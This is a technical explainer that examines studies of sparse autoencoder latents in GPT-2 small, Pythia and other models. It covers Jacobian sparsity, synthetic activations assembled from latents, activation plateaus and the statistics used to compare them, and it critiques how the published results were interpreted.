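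A readable latent may reflect the text given to the model rather than anything the model learned to do with it. Heimersheim and Mendel had a similar worry about GPT-2 small.

### Measuring links between latents

A test aimed at computation should be better at telling trained and random models apart. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) proposed one for the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes each token separately. The researchers trained one autoencoder on the MLP's inputs and another on its outputs, then measured how many input latents affect each output latent. If the latents match the variables in the computation, each output latent should depend on only a few input latents.

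The *Jacobian* is a table of these dependencies. Its entry for output latent i and input latent j is

Jᵢⱼ = ∂(value of output latent i) / ∂(value of input latent j)

Each autoencoder allows 32 active latents per token, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries in the table can differ from zero. The training loss for an ordinary pair of autoencoders does not depend on this table. A *Jacobian sparse autoencoder* adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries' absolute values, which favors latents with few strong links.

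For example, at layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, an input latent and an output latent are both active just before "'t" in words like "didn't" and "couldn't". The entry linking them reaches a magnitude of 0.40, so raising the input latent by 0.1 changes the output latent by about 0.04. The average magnitude across pairs of latents at that layer is about 0.002.

A derivative describes only small changes, but here it usually predicts large ones too. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input latent by 1 (a typical value is 2.5), the derivative correctly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs. In a separate sample of 10,000 pairs, the relation between the two latents was linear for 88%.

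In trained models, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries. Reconstruction became slightly worse, and the latents remained about as interpretable as ordinary ones. Farnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Pythia models with random weights and counted how many of the 1,024 possible entries exceeded various small thresholds. Averaged over 10 million tokens, trained models had substantially fewer such entries than random ones, and the penalty reduced the number by a larger proportion in trained models.

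With ordinary autoencoders, the trained model's table was only somewhat sparser than the random model's. This comparison is the more relevant one for ordinary latents, and it suggests that they match the MLP's computation a little better than chance. Most of the difference appeared only when the training objective rewarded sparse links.

The count has a weakness because it depends on the size of the entries. If training only made an MLP's outputs ten times smaller, an entry of 0.05 would become 0.005 and fall below a threshold of 0.01. The table would seem sparser even though every output latent still depended on the same input latents in the same proportions.

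Farnik and colleagues addressed this problem when comparing their autoencoders with ordinary ones. Suppose a table has one entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.1, so its sum is 11 and its largest entry is 1. Shrinking every entry tenfold reduces both numbers tenfold, whereas deleting the small entries reduces the sum to 1 and leaves the largest entry unchanged. Using measures like these, they found that the penalty made the entries slightly smaller overall but mostly made the table sparser. They compared two kinds of autoencoder on a trained model, so their result doesn't rule out a difference of scale between trained and random models. A simple test would be to divide each table's entries by their overall size before counting.

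### What random models can show about decoder directions

In the first version of their paper, Heap and colleagues suggested that autoencoders give only limited insight into what a model has learned. In the later version, they wrote that their result doesn't imply that autoencoders trained on real models fail to find meaningful features. The later reading is better because two autoencoders trained on different models can get the same score for different reasons, as the entropy results show.

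A latent that only identifies a token may still be a feature in a trained model. The model needs the information that the current word is "vegetables" to predict the next one, so its later layers probably use it. The same latent in a random model would also affect later layers, since random weights still compute something, but training would not have made that effect useful. An autoencoder trained only on activations could find the latent in either model.

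The Jacobian, unlike the interpretability score, depends on the input latents' decoder directions. But Farnik and colleagues' control changes the model rather than those directions, so it doesn't show whether latents do better than random directions within the same trained model. Computing the Jacobian with a frozen decoder on the input side would test that more directly.

The perturbation experiments could also use a random model. One could train autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a re-randomised copy, then perturb each model's activations along its own latents and along covariance-matched mixtures. If latents had the same advantage over the mixtures in both models, learned computation couldn't explain it. A larger advantage in the trained model would be evidence that training had made the later layers especially sensitive to the latent directions.

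## Building whole activations out of latents

The perturbation experiments described so far pushed a model along one latent at a time. Giglemiani and colleagues instead built whole artificial activations from latents and tested whether GPT-2 small responds to them as it does to real ones. Heimersheim and Mendel had proposed this kind of work in July 2024 because they wanted evidence about latents that doesn't depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Giglemiani's team did the work at LASR Labs, a London AI safety research programme, with Heimersheim as supervisor.

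### The procedure

The pushes follow the basic experiment, with 100 steps of length 0.5 at the last token of a ten-token text, as its activation enters layer 1 (the second layer, since the numbering starts at 0). The direction always points from the base activation A to a target T:

D = (T − A)/‖T − A‖

Giglemiani and colleagues locate the blow-up at the step of maximum slope, where the L2 distance after the last layer rises fastest. For example, if the distance is 12 at step 39, 15 at step 40, 31 at step 41 and 38 at step 42, the largest rise is 16, from step 40 to step 41, so the blow-up is at step 41. By that step, the push has covered a length of 20.5.

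The blow-up is easier to find when researchers push at an early layer and measure at a late one. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 study of GPT-2 Large, found that the blow-up gets sharper with every layer between the push and the measurement. The blow-up vanished when the researchers froze the outputs of the MLPs, but freezing the attention outputs had little effect.

Giglemiani and colleagues made 1,000 pushes towards each kind of target. Their two reference kinds were real activations from other texts and random points matched to the covariance of 32,000 real activations. Both kinds are an average distance of about 40 from the base activation.

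### Comparing two sets of blow-ups

Each kind of target produces 1,000 blow-up steps, so Giglemiani and colleagues compared whole distributions using the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic*. For each sample, a curve shows the share of values below each point. The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, as NIST's *Kolmogorov Smirnov Two Sample* explains. It is 0 for identical samples and 1 for samples that don't overlap.

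Suppose five pushes towards real targets blow up at steps 36, 39, 41, 44 and 48, and five pushes towards random points blow up at steps 43, 49, 52, 56 and 61. By step 48, all five pushes towards real targets have blown up, but only one of the five towards random points has. The gap between these fractions is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and no other step gives a larger gap, so the KS statistic is 0.8.

Two samples from the same distribution also differ slightly by chance. With 1,000 independent values in each, the statistic exceeds about 0.06 only 5% of the time (1.358 × √(2/1000)).

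### Three recipes for an artificial activation

All three recipes encode the base activation to get a list of active latents and their activation values. They then replace each latent with a different one, keeping the activation value the same, and decode the new list into an activation. The recipes differ in how they choose the replacements.

For a *synthetic-random* activation, the replacements are arbitrary latents from the dictionary.

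For a *synthetic-baseline* activation, each replacement comes from the ten latents closest in sparsity to the original. Sparsity here means how rarely a single latent is active.

A *synthetic-structured* activation takes more work:

1. Find the top latent of the base activation, the one with the highest activation value.
2. List the 100 live latents closest to it in sparsity.
3. From this list, choose the latent whose cosine similarity to the base's top latent is closest to 0.42. It becomes the new top latent.
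4. For every other active latent, compute its cosine similarity to the base's top latent, and replace it with a latent that has the same similarity to the new top latent.

The figure of 0.42 is the average cosine similarity between two real activations, after subtracting the decoder's bias from both. The top latent is treated separately because it supplies about 49% of the total activation strength on average, while the next strongest supplies about 10%.

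An invented base activation with three active latents shows how the last two recipes differ. The third column gives the share of tokens on which each latent is active.

| Latent | Activation value | Active on | Cosine similarity to its top latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, top | 20 | 1.00% | 1 |
| Base, second | 6 | 0.10% | 0.30 |
| Base, third | 4 | 0.02% | 0.10 |
| Synthetic-baseline, top | 20 | 1.01% | 1 |
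| Synthetic-baseline, second | 6 | 0.10% | 0.05 |
| Synthetic-baseline, third | 4 | 0.02% | −0.05 |
| Synthetic-structured, top | 20 | 0.97% | 1 |
| Synthetic-structured, second | 6 | 2.50% | 0.30 |
| Synthetic-structured, third | 4 | 0.40% | 0.10 |

The synthetic-baseline activation keeps the sparsity of all three latents but not their similarities. The synthetic-structured activation adds the similarities to the top latent as a constraint, but it keeps the sparsity constraint only for the top latent and drops it for all the weaker ones.

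The similarities matter because latents that point partly the same way reinforce each other. Without the bias, the base activation's component along the direction of its top latent is 20 + 6·0.30 + 4·0.10 = 22.2. The synthetic-structured activation has the same component along its own top latent, while the synthetic-baseline activation has 20 + 6·0.05 − 4·0.05 = 20.1. Neither recipe controls how similar the second and third latents are to each other.

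Borrowing from the base activation does not seem to give the artificial activations an unfair advantage. Giglemiani and colleagues got the same results when they borrowed from a different real activation.

### Where the blow-ups happen

Multiplying each step by 0.5 gives the length of the push at the blow-up. The last column compares each distribution with the one for real targets.

| Target | Mean step | Mean length | Standard deviation of length | KS distance from real |
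|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.1 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Synthetic-structured | 43.5 | 21.7 | 6.4 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 49.6 | 24.8 | 6.6 | 0.28 |
| Random | 52.5 | 26.2 | 5.1 | 0.45 |

Pushing an activation towards another real activation sharply changes the model's output about halfway to the target, while pushing it towards a random point does so about two thirds of the way there. The targets are about 40 away on average.

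LASR Labs' summary, *Evaluating synthetic activations composed of SAE latents*, bases the claim about random directions on the last two rows. It bases the claim about relations on the gap between synthetic-baseline and real activations, and on the fact that synthetic-structured activations match real ones more closely.

### How much latents add over random points

Synthetic-baseline activations have a small advantage over random points. The blow-up comes 1.4 units of length earlier, a quarter of the 5.7 units that separate real activations from random points. The 1.4-unit difference is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the distributions for synthetic-baseline activations and random points overlap heavily. If the distributions were normal, a push towards a synthetic-baseline activation would blow up before a push towards a random point only about 57% of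 the time, compared with about 78% for a push towards a real activation.

Arbitrary latents have even less effect. In a separate run, synthetic-random activations had a mean blow-up step of 51.3, compared with 52.5 for random points, a difference of 0.6 units of length. Their KS distance from real targets was 0.39, against 0.44 for random points. If decoder directions were informative in themselves, arbitrary ones should give much of the advantage too. With fixed steps, most of the advantage appears only once the recipe also matches how often the latents are active, so it can't come from the directions alone.

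Building the random points from about 21 parts, like the artificial activations, would produce essentially the same control. Suppose we draw 21 vectors from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations, multiply them by fixed strengths and add them up. The sum is also normally distributed, and its covariance differs only in scale. The same is true for any number of vectors. Any advantage of the artificial activations must therefore come from which directions they contain, or from incidental differences such as their distance from the base.

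### How much the relations add

The evidence about relations is stronger. Synthetic-baseline activations need pushes 4.3 units longer than real activations do, while synthetic-structured activations need pushes only 1.2 units longer. The structured recipe removes nearly three quarters of this difference, but not all of it, since a KS distance of 0.11 is well above the 0.06 expected from chance.

Synthetic-baseline activations could fall short even if relations between latents didn't matter, because the recipe can give latents implausible values. Each new latent takes the activation value of the latent it replaces, so a latent that normally has a value of 2 may receive a value of 20, which would never occur on ordinary text. However, the structured recipe borrows values in the same way and does much better, so implausible values are probably not the main problem.

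Distance is a more serious alternative explanation. Synthetic-baseline activations are further from the base than synthetic-structured ones, and Giglemiani and colleagues found that the two kinds differ less when the push is measured as a fraction of the distance to the target.

The measure is also open to question, because every push here follows a difference direction, and the gap between real and random targets almost disappeared when Lee and Heimersheim used mixture directions at layer 6. One could repeat the experiment with mixtures by pushing along the difference between two artificial activations. But if real and random mixtures have nearly the same effect at layer 1 too, it would be hard to tell which of them the artificial mixtures resemble more.

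### Reconstruction error is not the cause

The decoder produces the artificial activations, but it can't reproduce real activations exactly, so the artificial ones might behave differently just because the autoencoder is imperfect. To test this, Giglemiani and colleagues encoded and decoded real target activations without replacing any latents, then pushed towards these reconstructions.

The mean blow-up step was 41.5 for the reconstructions and 41.1 for the real targets, with a KS distance of 0.02, well within what chance would produce. When the step is measured as a fraction of the distance to the target, the KS distance rises to 0.11, so the reconstruction loses something. But this loss is much too small to explain the shortfall of synthetic-baseline activations, which must come from the choice of latents.

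This result also shows that a sum of latents can behave almost exactly like a real activation, if the encoder found those latents together in one. Rejecting the bag of latents therefore means only that latents can't be freely replaced with others. The result is weak evidence about whether the latents are features, because a reconstruction lies close to a real activation, and the model would probably respond similarly to any point that close, even one built from directions it doesn't use.

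### Other ways to locate the blow-up

The step of maximum slope is a fragile measure because one noisy jump in the curve can determine it. Giglemiani and colleagues acknowledge that their curves vary a lot and that the measure assumes smooth ones, so they tried three alternatives.

The first uses the area under the curve. Let f(x) be the L2 distance at step x. For each x, they compare a triangle with the curve itself:

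R(x) = ½·x·f(x) / (area under f from 0 to x)

They define the blow-up as the step where R is largest. For a straight line, R is always 1. If f stays at 5 for 40 steps and jumps to 100 at step 41, the triangle has an area of 2,050 and the area under the curve is about 250, so R is about 8. If f then stays at 100, R falls to 1.4 by step 60. R therefore peaks at the jump, but it depends on the whole curve up to that point.

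The second alternative still uses the maximum slope, but applies it to the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities. The third marks the beginning of the rise as the first step at which the slope differs from the initial slope by more than 10%.

| Measure | Random | Synthetic-baseline | Synthetic-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum slope of L2 distance | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Area under the curve | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
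| Maximum slope of KL divergence | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| First departure from linearity | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The numbers are KS distances from real targets. Using area or KL divergence instead gives the same order as the main result. The agreement with KL divergence is weaker evidence, because KL divergence shows a jump even when no layers remain to create one.

The order changes when the measure is the first departure from linearity, with synthetic-baseline activations now further from real ones than random points are. Pushes towards real activations leave the straight line after 12.1 units of length on average, compared with 14.9 for pushes towards random points and 16.5 for pushes towards synthetic-baseline activations. By this measure, replacing latents with others of similar sparsity is worse than using no latents, which counts against the claim that latents carry more information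 than random directions.

Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the curves for synthetic-baseline activations start steeper. The threshold is a percentage of the initial slope, so the slope of a steeper curve has to change more before the curve counts as nonlinear. For instance, if the threshold is 10% and two curves both steepen by 0.01 per step, one with an initial slope of 1 reaches the threshold after 10 steps, and one with an initial slope of 2 after 20.

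If this is right, short pushes towards synthetic-baseline activations change the later layers more than short pushes towards random points do, and the late departure is partly an artefact of the threshold. Comparing the initial slopes would settle this. But a larger effect from short pushes would still not fully support the original argument, because error correction should suppress small changes.

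Synthetic-structured activations stay close to real ones on all four measures, with KS distances between 0.09 and 0.13. The claim about relations therefore depends much less on the choice of measure than the claim about random directions does.

### One layer of one model

Giglemiani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was narrow. They tested one layer of GPT-2 small with one set of autoencoders, and perturbed only the last position of ten-token texts.

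The choice of layer may matter a lot. Heap and colleagues found that early latents in Pythia tend to respond to particular tokens. If the same is true at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, a method that picks latents freely could activate latents for several different tokens at once, although each position in a text holds only one. Such an activation would never occur on real text, and the model's output might be unusual for that reason. Relations between more abstract latents at later layers could matter more or less.

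A more recent study suggests that the problem isn't limited to GPT-2. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and used ordinary text instead of artificial activations. They started with prompts such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five compatible adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". They made 200 such sequences and recorded which latents were active on the noun each time. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so under a simple bag of features the noun should keep its latents and gain some for the adjective.

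When sufficiently wide autoencoders were given artificial data with known features, the latents active for two features together were close to the union of those active for each feature alone. On real prompts, Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how much people think an adjective changes a concept and how much it changes the set of active latents. They conclude that latents don't combine as a simple unordered collection outside idealised settings.

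Their hypothesis is related to the one that Giglemiani and colleagues tested, but it is different, because a noun could lose some of its latents when an adjective appears even if an activation could be realistic whatever latents it contained. The autoencoder might cause this loss, for example if one latent covers shovels in general and another replaces it for yellow tools. Or the model itself may represent the noun differently after reading the adjective. The result therefore supports the view that the latents in an activation depend on one another, but it doesn't show that the model's later layers respond to those relations, which only the perturbation experiment tests directly.

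## Whether cosine similarity explains the closer match

Giglemiani and colleagues attribute the closer match of synthetic-structured activations to the relations between latents, which they imitated by matching cosine similarities. But cosine similarities also determine the length of a sum of latents and its distance from the base activation. With fixed steps, the blow-up tends to come earlier when the target is nearer, so distance might explain most of the closer match.

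### How the latents in a real activation are arranged

Giglemiani and colleagues measured the latents in 2,000 real activations. Two latents active at the same token have an average cosine similarity of 0.29, far higher than for random directions, and the weaker latents have an average similarity of 0.18 to the strongest one. Both distributions peak at 0, so many pairs are almost perpendicular, but others point in quite similar directions.

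Latents that point partly the same way add up to a longer vector. If the latents have strengths f₁, f₂, … and cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between latents i and j, then

‖f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …‖² = (f₁² + f₂² + …) + 2(f₁f₂c₁₂ + f₁f₃c₁₃ + f₂f₃c₂₃ + …)

The published averages give a rough idea of the size of this effect. This estimate assumes that the strengths of the 21 active latents add up to 1, with 0.49 for the top latent, 0.10 for the next, and the remaining 0.41 divided equally among the other 19. The squares of the strengths then add up to 0.26. Pairs that include the top latent add 0.09 and all other pairs add 0.07, so the squared length is 0.42 and the length is 0.65. If all the latents were perpendicular, the length would be 0.51, so the similarities make the activation nearly 30% longer.

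The synthetic-structured recipe reproduces only part of this arrangement, because it leaves out the similarities among the weaker latents. Giglemiani and colleagues acknowledge that the similarities in their artificial activations don't closely match those in real activations.

### Two different uses of cosine similarity

The recipe matches similarities between latents inside the artificial activation. It also picks a new top latent whose cosine similarity to the base activation's top latent is close to 0.42. This second constraint relates the artificial activation to the base activation, rather than relating latents within the same activation.

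The tie to the base brings the target closer. If both top latents have strength a and their directions d and d′ have cosine similarity c, the squared distance between them is

‖a·d − a·d′‖² = a² + a² − 2a²c = 2a²(1 − c)

At a similarity of 0.42 they are 1.08a apart, and at 0 they are 1.41a apart, so the constraint brings them about 24% closer.

The distance between the whole activations shrinks by less, because the other latents contribute to it too. Real activations are about 40 apart, and their average cosine similarity, measured from the decoder's bias, is 0.42. They must therefore lie about 37 from the bias. By the estimate above, that length corresponds to a total strength of about 57, of which the top latent has 28. Changing the top latents' similarity from 0.42 to 0 would add 2 × 28² × 0.42, or about 660, to the squared distance. A target 39 away would then be about 47 away.

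The similarities inside the artificial activation tend to have the opposite effect, because they make the target longer, which usually puts it further from the base.

### Measuring the push as a fraction of the distance

To remove the effect of distance, Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the experiment with *relative steps*. Instead of moving 0.5 units at a time, each push covers the whole distance from the base A to the target T in 100 equal steps:

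perturbed activation at step n = (1 − n/100)·A + (n/100)·T

At step 50 the activation is half base and half target, however far apart the two are. Pushes towards real targets nearly always blow up between steps 30 and 70. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the model treats the blend as the base activation plus noise until about step 30, and as the target plus noise after about step 70. An average blow-up near step 50 makes sense for two real activations, because either one could have been the base.

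The table shows both versions of the experiment. The fixed-step figures come from a second run and differ slightly from the main results. The distances to the targets are estimates, calculated by dividing the average length of the push at the blow-up by the average fraction of the distance it had covered. For real and random targets, these estimates agree with the published average of about 40.

| Target | Estimated distance | KS from real, fixed steps | Average blow-up, share of the way | KS from real, relative steps |
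|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40 | 0 | 52% | 0 |
| Synthetic-structured without the tie to the base | 46 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.17 |
| Synthetic-random | 46 | 0.39 | 55% | 0.19 |
| Synthetic-structured | 39 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 44 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.27 |
| Random | 40 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.62 |

Synthetic-structured activations are far closer to real ones than any other artificial kind when steps are fixed, but not when steps are relative. With relative steps, activations made from arbitrary latents, chosen without regard to sparsity or similarity, are at least as close, and the closest match comes from structured activations made without the 0.42 constraint.

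Giglemiani and colleagues write that sparsity is important in the relative-step version, and that both synthetic-structured and synthetic-baseline activations therefore outperform synthetic-random ones, but their table shows the reverse. A misprint in one cell is unlikely to explain this, because the average blow-up for synthetic-random activations is also closer to the average for real activations. Their short summary of the study doesn't mention the relative-step result.

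All four kinds of artificial activation are still much closer to real activations than random points are. Arbitrary latents close about 73% of the gap between the average blow-ups for random and real targets, compared with 11% when the steps are fixed, so distance largely explains why they did poorly in the main experiment. Removing the effect of distance weakens the claim that relations between latents matter, but strengthens the claim that latents capture more of the model's computation than random directions do.

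### Which constraint did the work

The version without the tie to the base separates the two uses of cosine similarity. It chooses the new top latent by sparsity alone, but still matches the weaker latents' similarities to that top latent. If relations between latents within an activation explain the closer match, this version should keep most of the advantage.

With fixed steps, matching only the similarities inside the activation gives no improvement over synthetic-baseline activations. Both have a KS distance of 0.31 from real targets. The KS distance falls to 0.11 only when the recipe also ties the target to the base, which reduces the distance between them from about 46 units to about 39. The similarities inside the activation could have a small benefit that the extra distance from the base hides, but the large improvement in the main experiment comes from the tie.

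With relative steps, this structured version scores 0.17, better than the 0.27 for synthetic-baseline activations. The internal similarities could explain the improvement, but the two recipes also differ in sparsity, which the structured one stops matching for the weaker latents. Synthetic-random activations match neither property and still score 0.19, so the internal similarities don't seem to be necessary for the improvement.

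### Length or fraction

Relative steps can also be biased. If a blow-up required a push of a certain length, dividing by the distance would favour distant targets. Pushes towards synthetic-random activations blow up after 25.7 units, hardly sooner than the 26.2 for random points. The gap is much larger as a fraction of the distance to the target, because synthetic-random activations are 46 units away and random points are 40.

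However, the fraction of the base that the push has replaced seems to predict the blow-up better than how far the push has gone. For real targets, the standard deviation of the blow-up is 25% of the average when measured in units of length, but only 14% when measured as a fraction. The fraction also gives a tighter distribution for each of the other five kinds of target.

The comparison between synthetic-structured activations and random points hardly depends on the scale, because the two are almost equally far from the base, at about 39 and 40 units. The blow-up comes after 21.7 units (56% of the way) for synthetic-structured activations and after 26.2 units (65%) for random points. Distance can't account for this difference, so it is the study's best evidence that a sum of latents affects the model differently from a random point.

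Relative steps also don't control the length of the blended activation. A straight line between two vectors of equal length passes through shorter ones, so *Activation plateaus* used curved paths that keep the length from dipping. The effect is probably small here. For two activations of length 56 that are 40 apart, the midpoint has length √(56² − 20²), or about 52. If they are 46 apart, the midpoint has length 51. The length could change more if the artificial targets are much shorter or longer than real activations.

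The other ways of locating the blow-up mostly agree that the advantage of the structured recipe shrinks. These are the KS distances from real targets with relative steps:

| Measure | Random | Synthetic-baseline | Synthetic-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Maximum slope of KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| First departure from linearity | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

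The exception is the first departure from linearity, where the structured recipe keeps a clear lead and synthetic-baseline activations do worse than random points. Giglemiani and colleagues take the late departure of synthetic-baseline activations as further evidence that relations between latents matter. Distance can't explain this result, so it is the best remaining evidence for that claim. But the measure depends on the slope at the start of the curve. They also don't report the measure for synthetic-random activations or for the version without the tie, so it is impossible to tell whether the internal similarities, the tie to the base or the change in sparsity produced the lead.

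### What base subtraction threatens

All of these pushes remove the base activation as they add the target, so a push towards a nearer target may blow up sooner because it removes the base faster. With fixed steps, a push of 20 units removes 51% of the base if the target is 39 units away, but 43% if it is 46 units away.

With relative steps, each step removes the same share of the base for every kind of target, so removal alone can't explain why latents outperform random points. But because the base is still being removed, the experiment measures how readily a target takes over as the base shrinks. This may differ from how strongly the model responds when a direction is added to an intact activation.

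This difference can matter. When Lee and Heimersheim used mixture directions, which leave the base in place, the gap between real and random targets almost vanished at layer 6. If the same happens at layer 1, a push made of real activations would have hardly any advantage over a random one, and similarity to real activations would no longer be a useful standard for judging latents. This experiment would then give little support to the claim that latents encode more about the model's computation than random directions do.

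Whether it happens at layer 1 is unknown. The layer 2 results in Lee's forum version suggest that subtraction matters less at an early layer when the measure is L2 distance, but they don't show whether real mixtures beat random ones there.

The objection applies less to comparisons among the artificial activations. With relative steps, they all lose the base at the same rate, so the comparison still shows no clear advantage for matching cosine similarities over choosing latents arbitrarily. The finding that reconstructions behave almost like the real targets also holds, because the two kinds of push are nearly identical. A narrower version of the first claim holds too, that a sum of latents can replace a real activation more easily than a random point can.

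### A test of the cosines alone

If the distances from the original experiment are still available, a first check could reuse its pushes. It would pair each push towards a synthetic-structured activation with a push towards a synthetic-baseline activation that is equally far away, then compare the blow-ups. At equal distances, fixed and relative steps must put the blow-ups in the same order, so the choice of scale would not affect which comes first.

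A full test would vary only the cosine similarities, holding constant the distance, the target's length, and the latents' sparsity and strengths. Raising the similarities normally makes the sum longer, but the test could change individual similarities while keeping their total contribution to the length the same.

| Version | Similarity of 1 and 2 | Similarity of 1 and 3 | Similarity of 2 and 3 | Length of the sum |
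|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities copied from a real activation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 23.4 |
| Similarities rearranged | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 23.4 |

The two versions have equal strengths and equal lengths. With a dictionary of 25,000 latents, one could generate many targets of both kinds and keep those that also match on sparsity and distance from the base. If the targets with copied similarities still produced blow-ups more like those of real targets, distance and length could not explain the closer match.

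The test should copy the similarities between all pairs of latents, not just those between the top latent and the others. It should also leave out *dead* latents, which are never active on ordinary text. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that, in some autoencoders, 10 to 100 latents have a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the autoencoder the researchers examined more closely, that neighbour was dead in every case. Selecting latents by cosine similarity alone could therefore include dead ones.

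A second control would rotate the artificial activation at random around the line from the decoder's bias to the base activation. This would preserve the strengths, the cosine similarities, the length and the distance, but the rotated parts would no longer be latents. If these targets blew up much later, matching the similarities would not be enough, and the specific directions in the activation would matter. The later layers receive only the sum of the latents, so a cosine similarity can affect them only by changing that sum.

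Finally, each comparison should be repeated with mixture directions, to see whether any gap is left to explain once the base stays in place.

### The nearest extensions

No one seems to have published a replication of the artificial-activation experiment on another model or layer, but several studies extend parts of it. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved between pairs of real activations in larger models, including OLMo-7B. The output again stayed nearly constant within a region of activation space and changed sharply at its boundary. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crossed one boundary. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training, and randomly initialised models did not have them. The sharp change between real activations therefore also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small, but the study did not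 test activations built from latents.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared latents with their blends in a larger model, but they made the two directions perpendicular before blending them, which reduces their cosine similarity to zero. Their results therefore can't show whether cosine similarity matters. For contrastive directions, they also discarded pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more, since making such a pair perpendicular would distort the concepts too much. Both choices are sensible for measuring error correction.

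Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, come closer to testing relations with the rest of the activation held fixed. They removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents on a prompt and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They then checked how well the sum of the latents' separate effects predicted the effect of removing them together. If two latents don't interact, and removing one lowers a score by 2 while removing the other lowers it by 3, removing both should lower it by 5. The share of the variation that such sums fail to predict measures how much the latents interact.

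The baseline replaced the 16 contributions with 16 blends of them that have the same total and span the same subspace, which makes it much stricter than an isotropic baseline. The latents' effects added up better than the blends' effects in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. On subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was about 2% for latents and 12% for blends.

The result supports the claim that latents are better units than random directions, but it may have a simpler explanation. If one latent supplies about half of the strength, as in GPT-2 small, the behaviour may depend mostly on whether that latent is present, and the effect of a single part is always additive. The blends spread that latent's strength over many parts, which have more chances to interact. Comparing only latents of similar strength would show how much this matters.

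Ma and colleagues also found that allowing for interactions between pairs of latents improved their predictions in all 18 cases, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.978 to 0.996. Latents therefore affect one another's influence on the output, but for these behaviours their separate effects already predicted most of the ranking. The study didn't compare the size of an interaction with the cosine similarity of the pair, although its measurements would allow it. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) treats similarity of decoder directions, of activation patterns and of causal effects as separate quantities, so the pairs that interact may not be the ones with similar directions.

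## Resistance to small perturbations, which the synthetic activations lack

Every push in the blow-up experiments starts at a real activation, and only the target varies. Giglemiani and colleagues also used artificial activations as starting points and random points as targets, to measure the width of the activation plateau around the starting point. Synthetic-structured activations behave fairly similarly to real ones as targets, but as starting points they resemble real ones no more than random points do.

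### Measuring the width of a plateau

Heimersheim and Mendel first reported plateaus in GPT-2 small in July 2024. They expected plateaus because a network that computes in superposition has to suppress interference. They pushed activations in random directions, starting either from real activations or from covariance-matched random ones. When they rotated a real activation at constant length, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. For an activation of typical length, 56, a 40-degree rotation is a move of about 38 (2 × 56 × sin 20°), almost the average distance to another real activation. When they started from random activations, the divergence rose immediately.

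Giglemiani and colleagues started from four kinds of activation: real, synthetic-baseline, synthetic-structured and covariance-matched random. They perturbed each kind 1,000 times, always towards a random activation, and recorded the first step at which the L2 distance after the last layer passed 20, so a later step means a wider plateau.

Plateaus were widest around real activations. The plateaus around synthetic-structured activations were narrower and looked similar to those around random points. Changes were steepest around synthetic-baseline activations.

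Giglemiani and colleagues describe the plateaus around artificial activations as "less pronounced" in their abstract, but they claim in their list of contributions that artificial activations have none. In *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a student's thesis proposal, Nonaka (2026) defines the plateau around an activation, for a given radius r, as the connected region in which the output stays within r of its original value. Because a neural network is continuous, every activation has some plateau by this definition, even in an untrained network. Giglemiani and colleagues in effect set r to 20 and compared widths, so "less pronounced" is the better description.

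On this test, latents have no advantage over random points, and choosing them by sparsity alone is worse than not using latents. This counts against the claim that latents carry more information about the model's computation, at least when they make up a whole activation. The result is more favorable to the claim that relations between latents matter, since synthetic-structured activations had wider plateaus than synthetic-baseline ones.

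Activation length could explain part of this difference. A push of 10 units at right angles to an activation turns it by about 10 degrees if its length is 56, and by about 14 degrees if its length is 40. Latents that point partly the same way add up to a longer vector, so synthetic-baseline activations may be shorter than synthetic-structured ones and turn further under the same push. Giglemiani and colleagues don't report these lengths. Starting from activations of equal length and rotating them, as Heimersheim and Mendel did, would remove the effect of length.

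### Which latents appear together

Reconstructions of real activations also have plateaus, so about 21 latents, with the values the encoder assigns them, are enough to produce one. This doesn't show that the latents are features, because a reconstruction is too close to a real activation. The autoencoder's reconstruction error can't be the main reason synthetic activations have narrower plateaus, so the main reason must be how the recipes choose and combine latents.

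The structured recipe matches each weaker latent's cosine similarity to the top latent, but this evidently isn't enough to reproduce the resistance to small perturbations. In a dictionary of 25,000 latents, many will have nearly the required similarity, and the recipe picks one regardless of the other latents in the activation. It could combine a latent for legal citations with one for cooking instructions, although no token in ordinary text would activate both. Giglemiani and colleagues left co-occurrence (which latents tend to be active together) to future work.

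The borrowed strengths may also be wrong. One could test this by keeping a real activation's latents and shuffling their values among them. If the plateau remained, the strengths would matter less than the combination of latents.

### Stable regions in larger models

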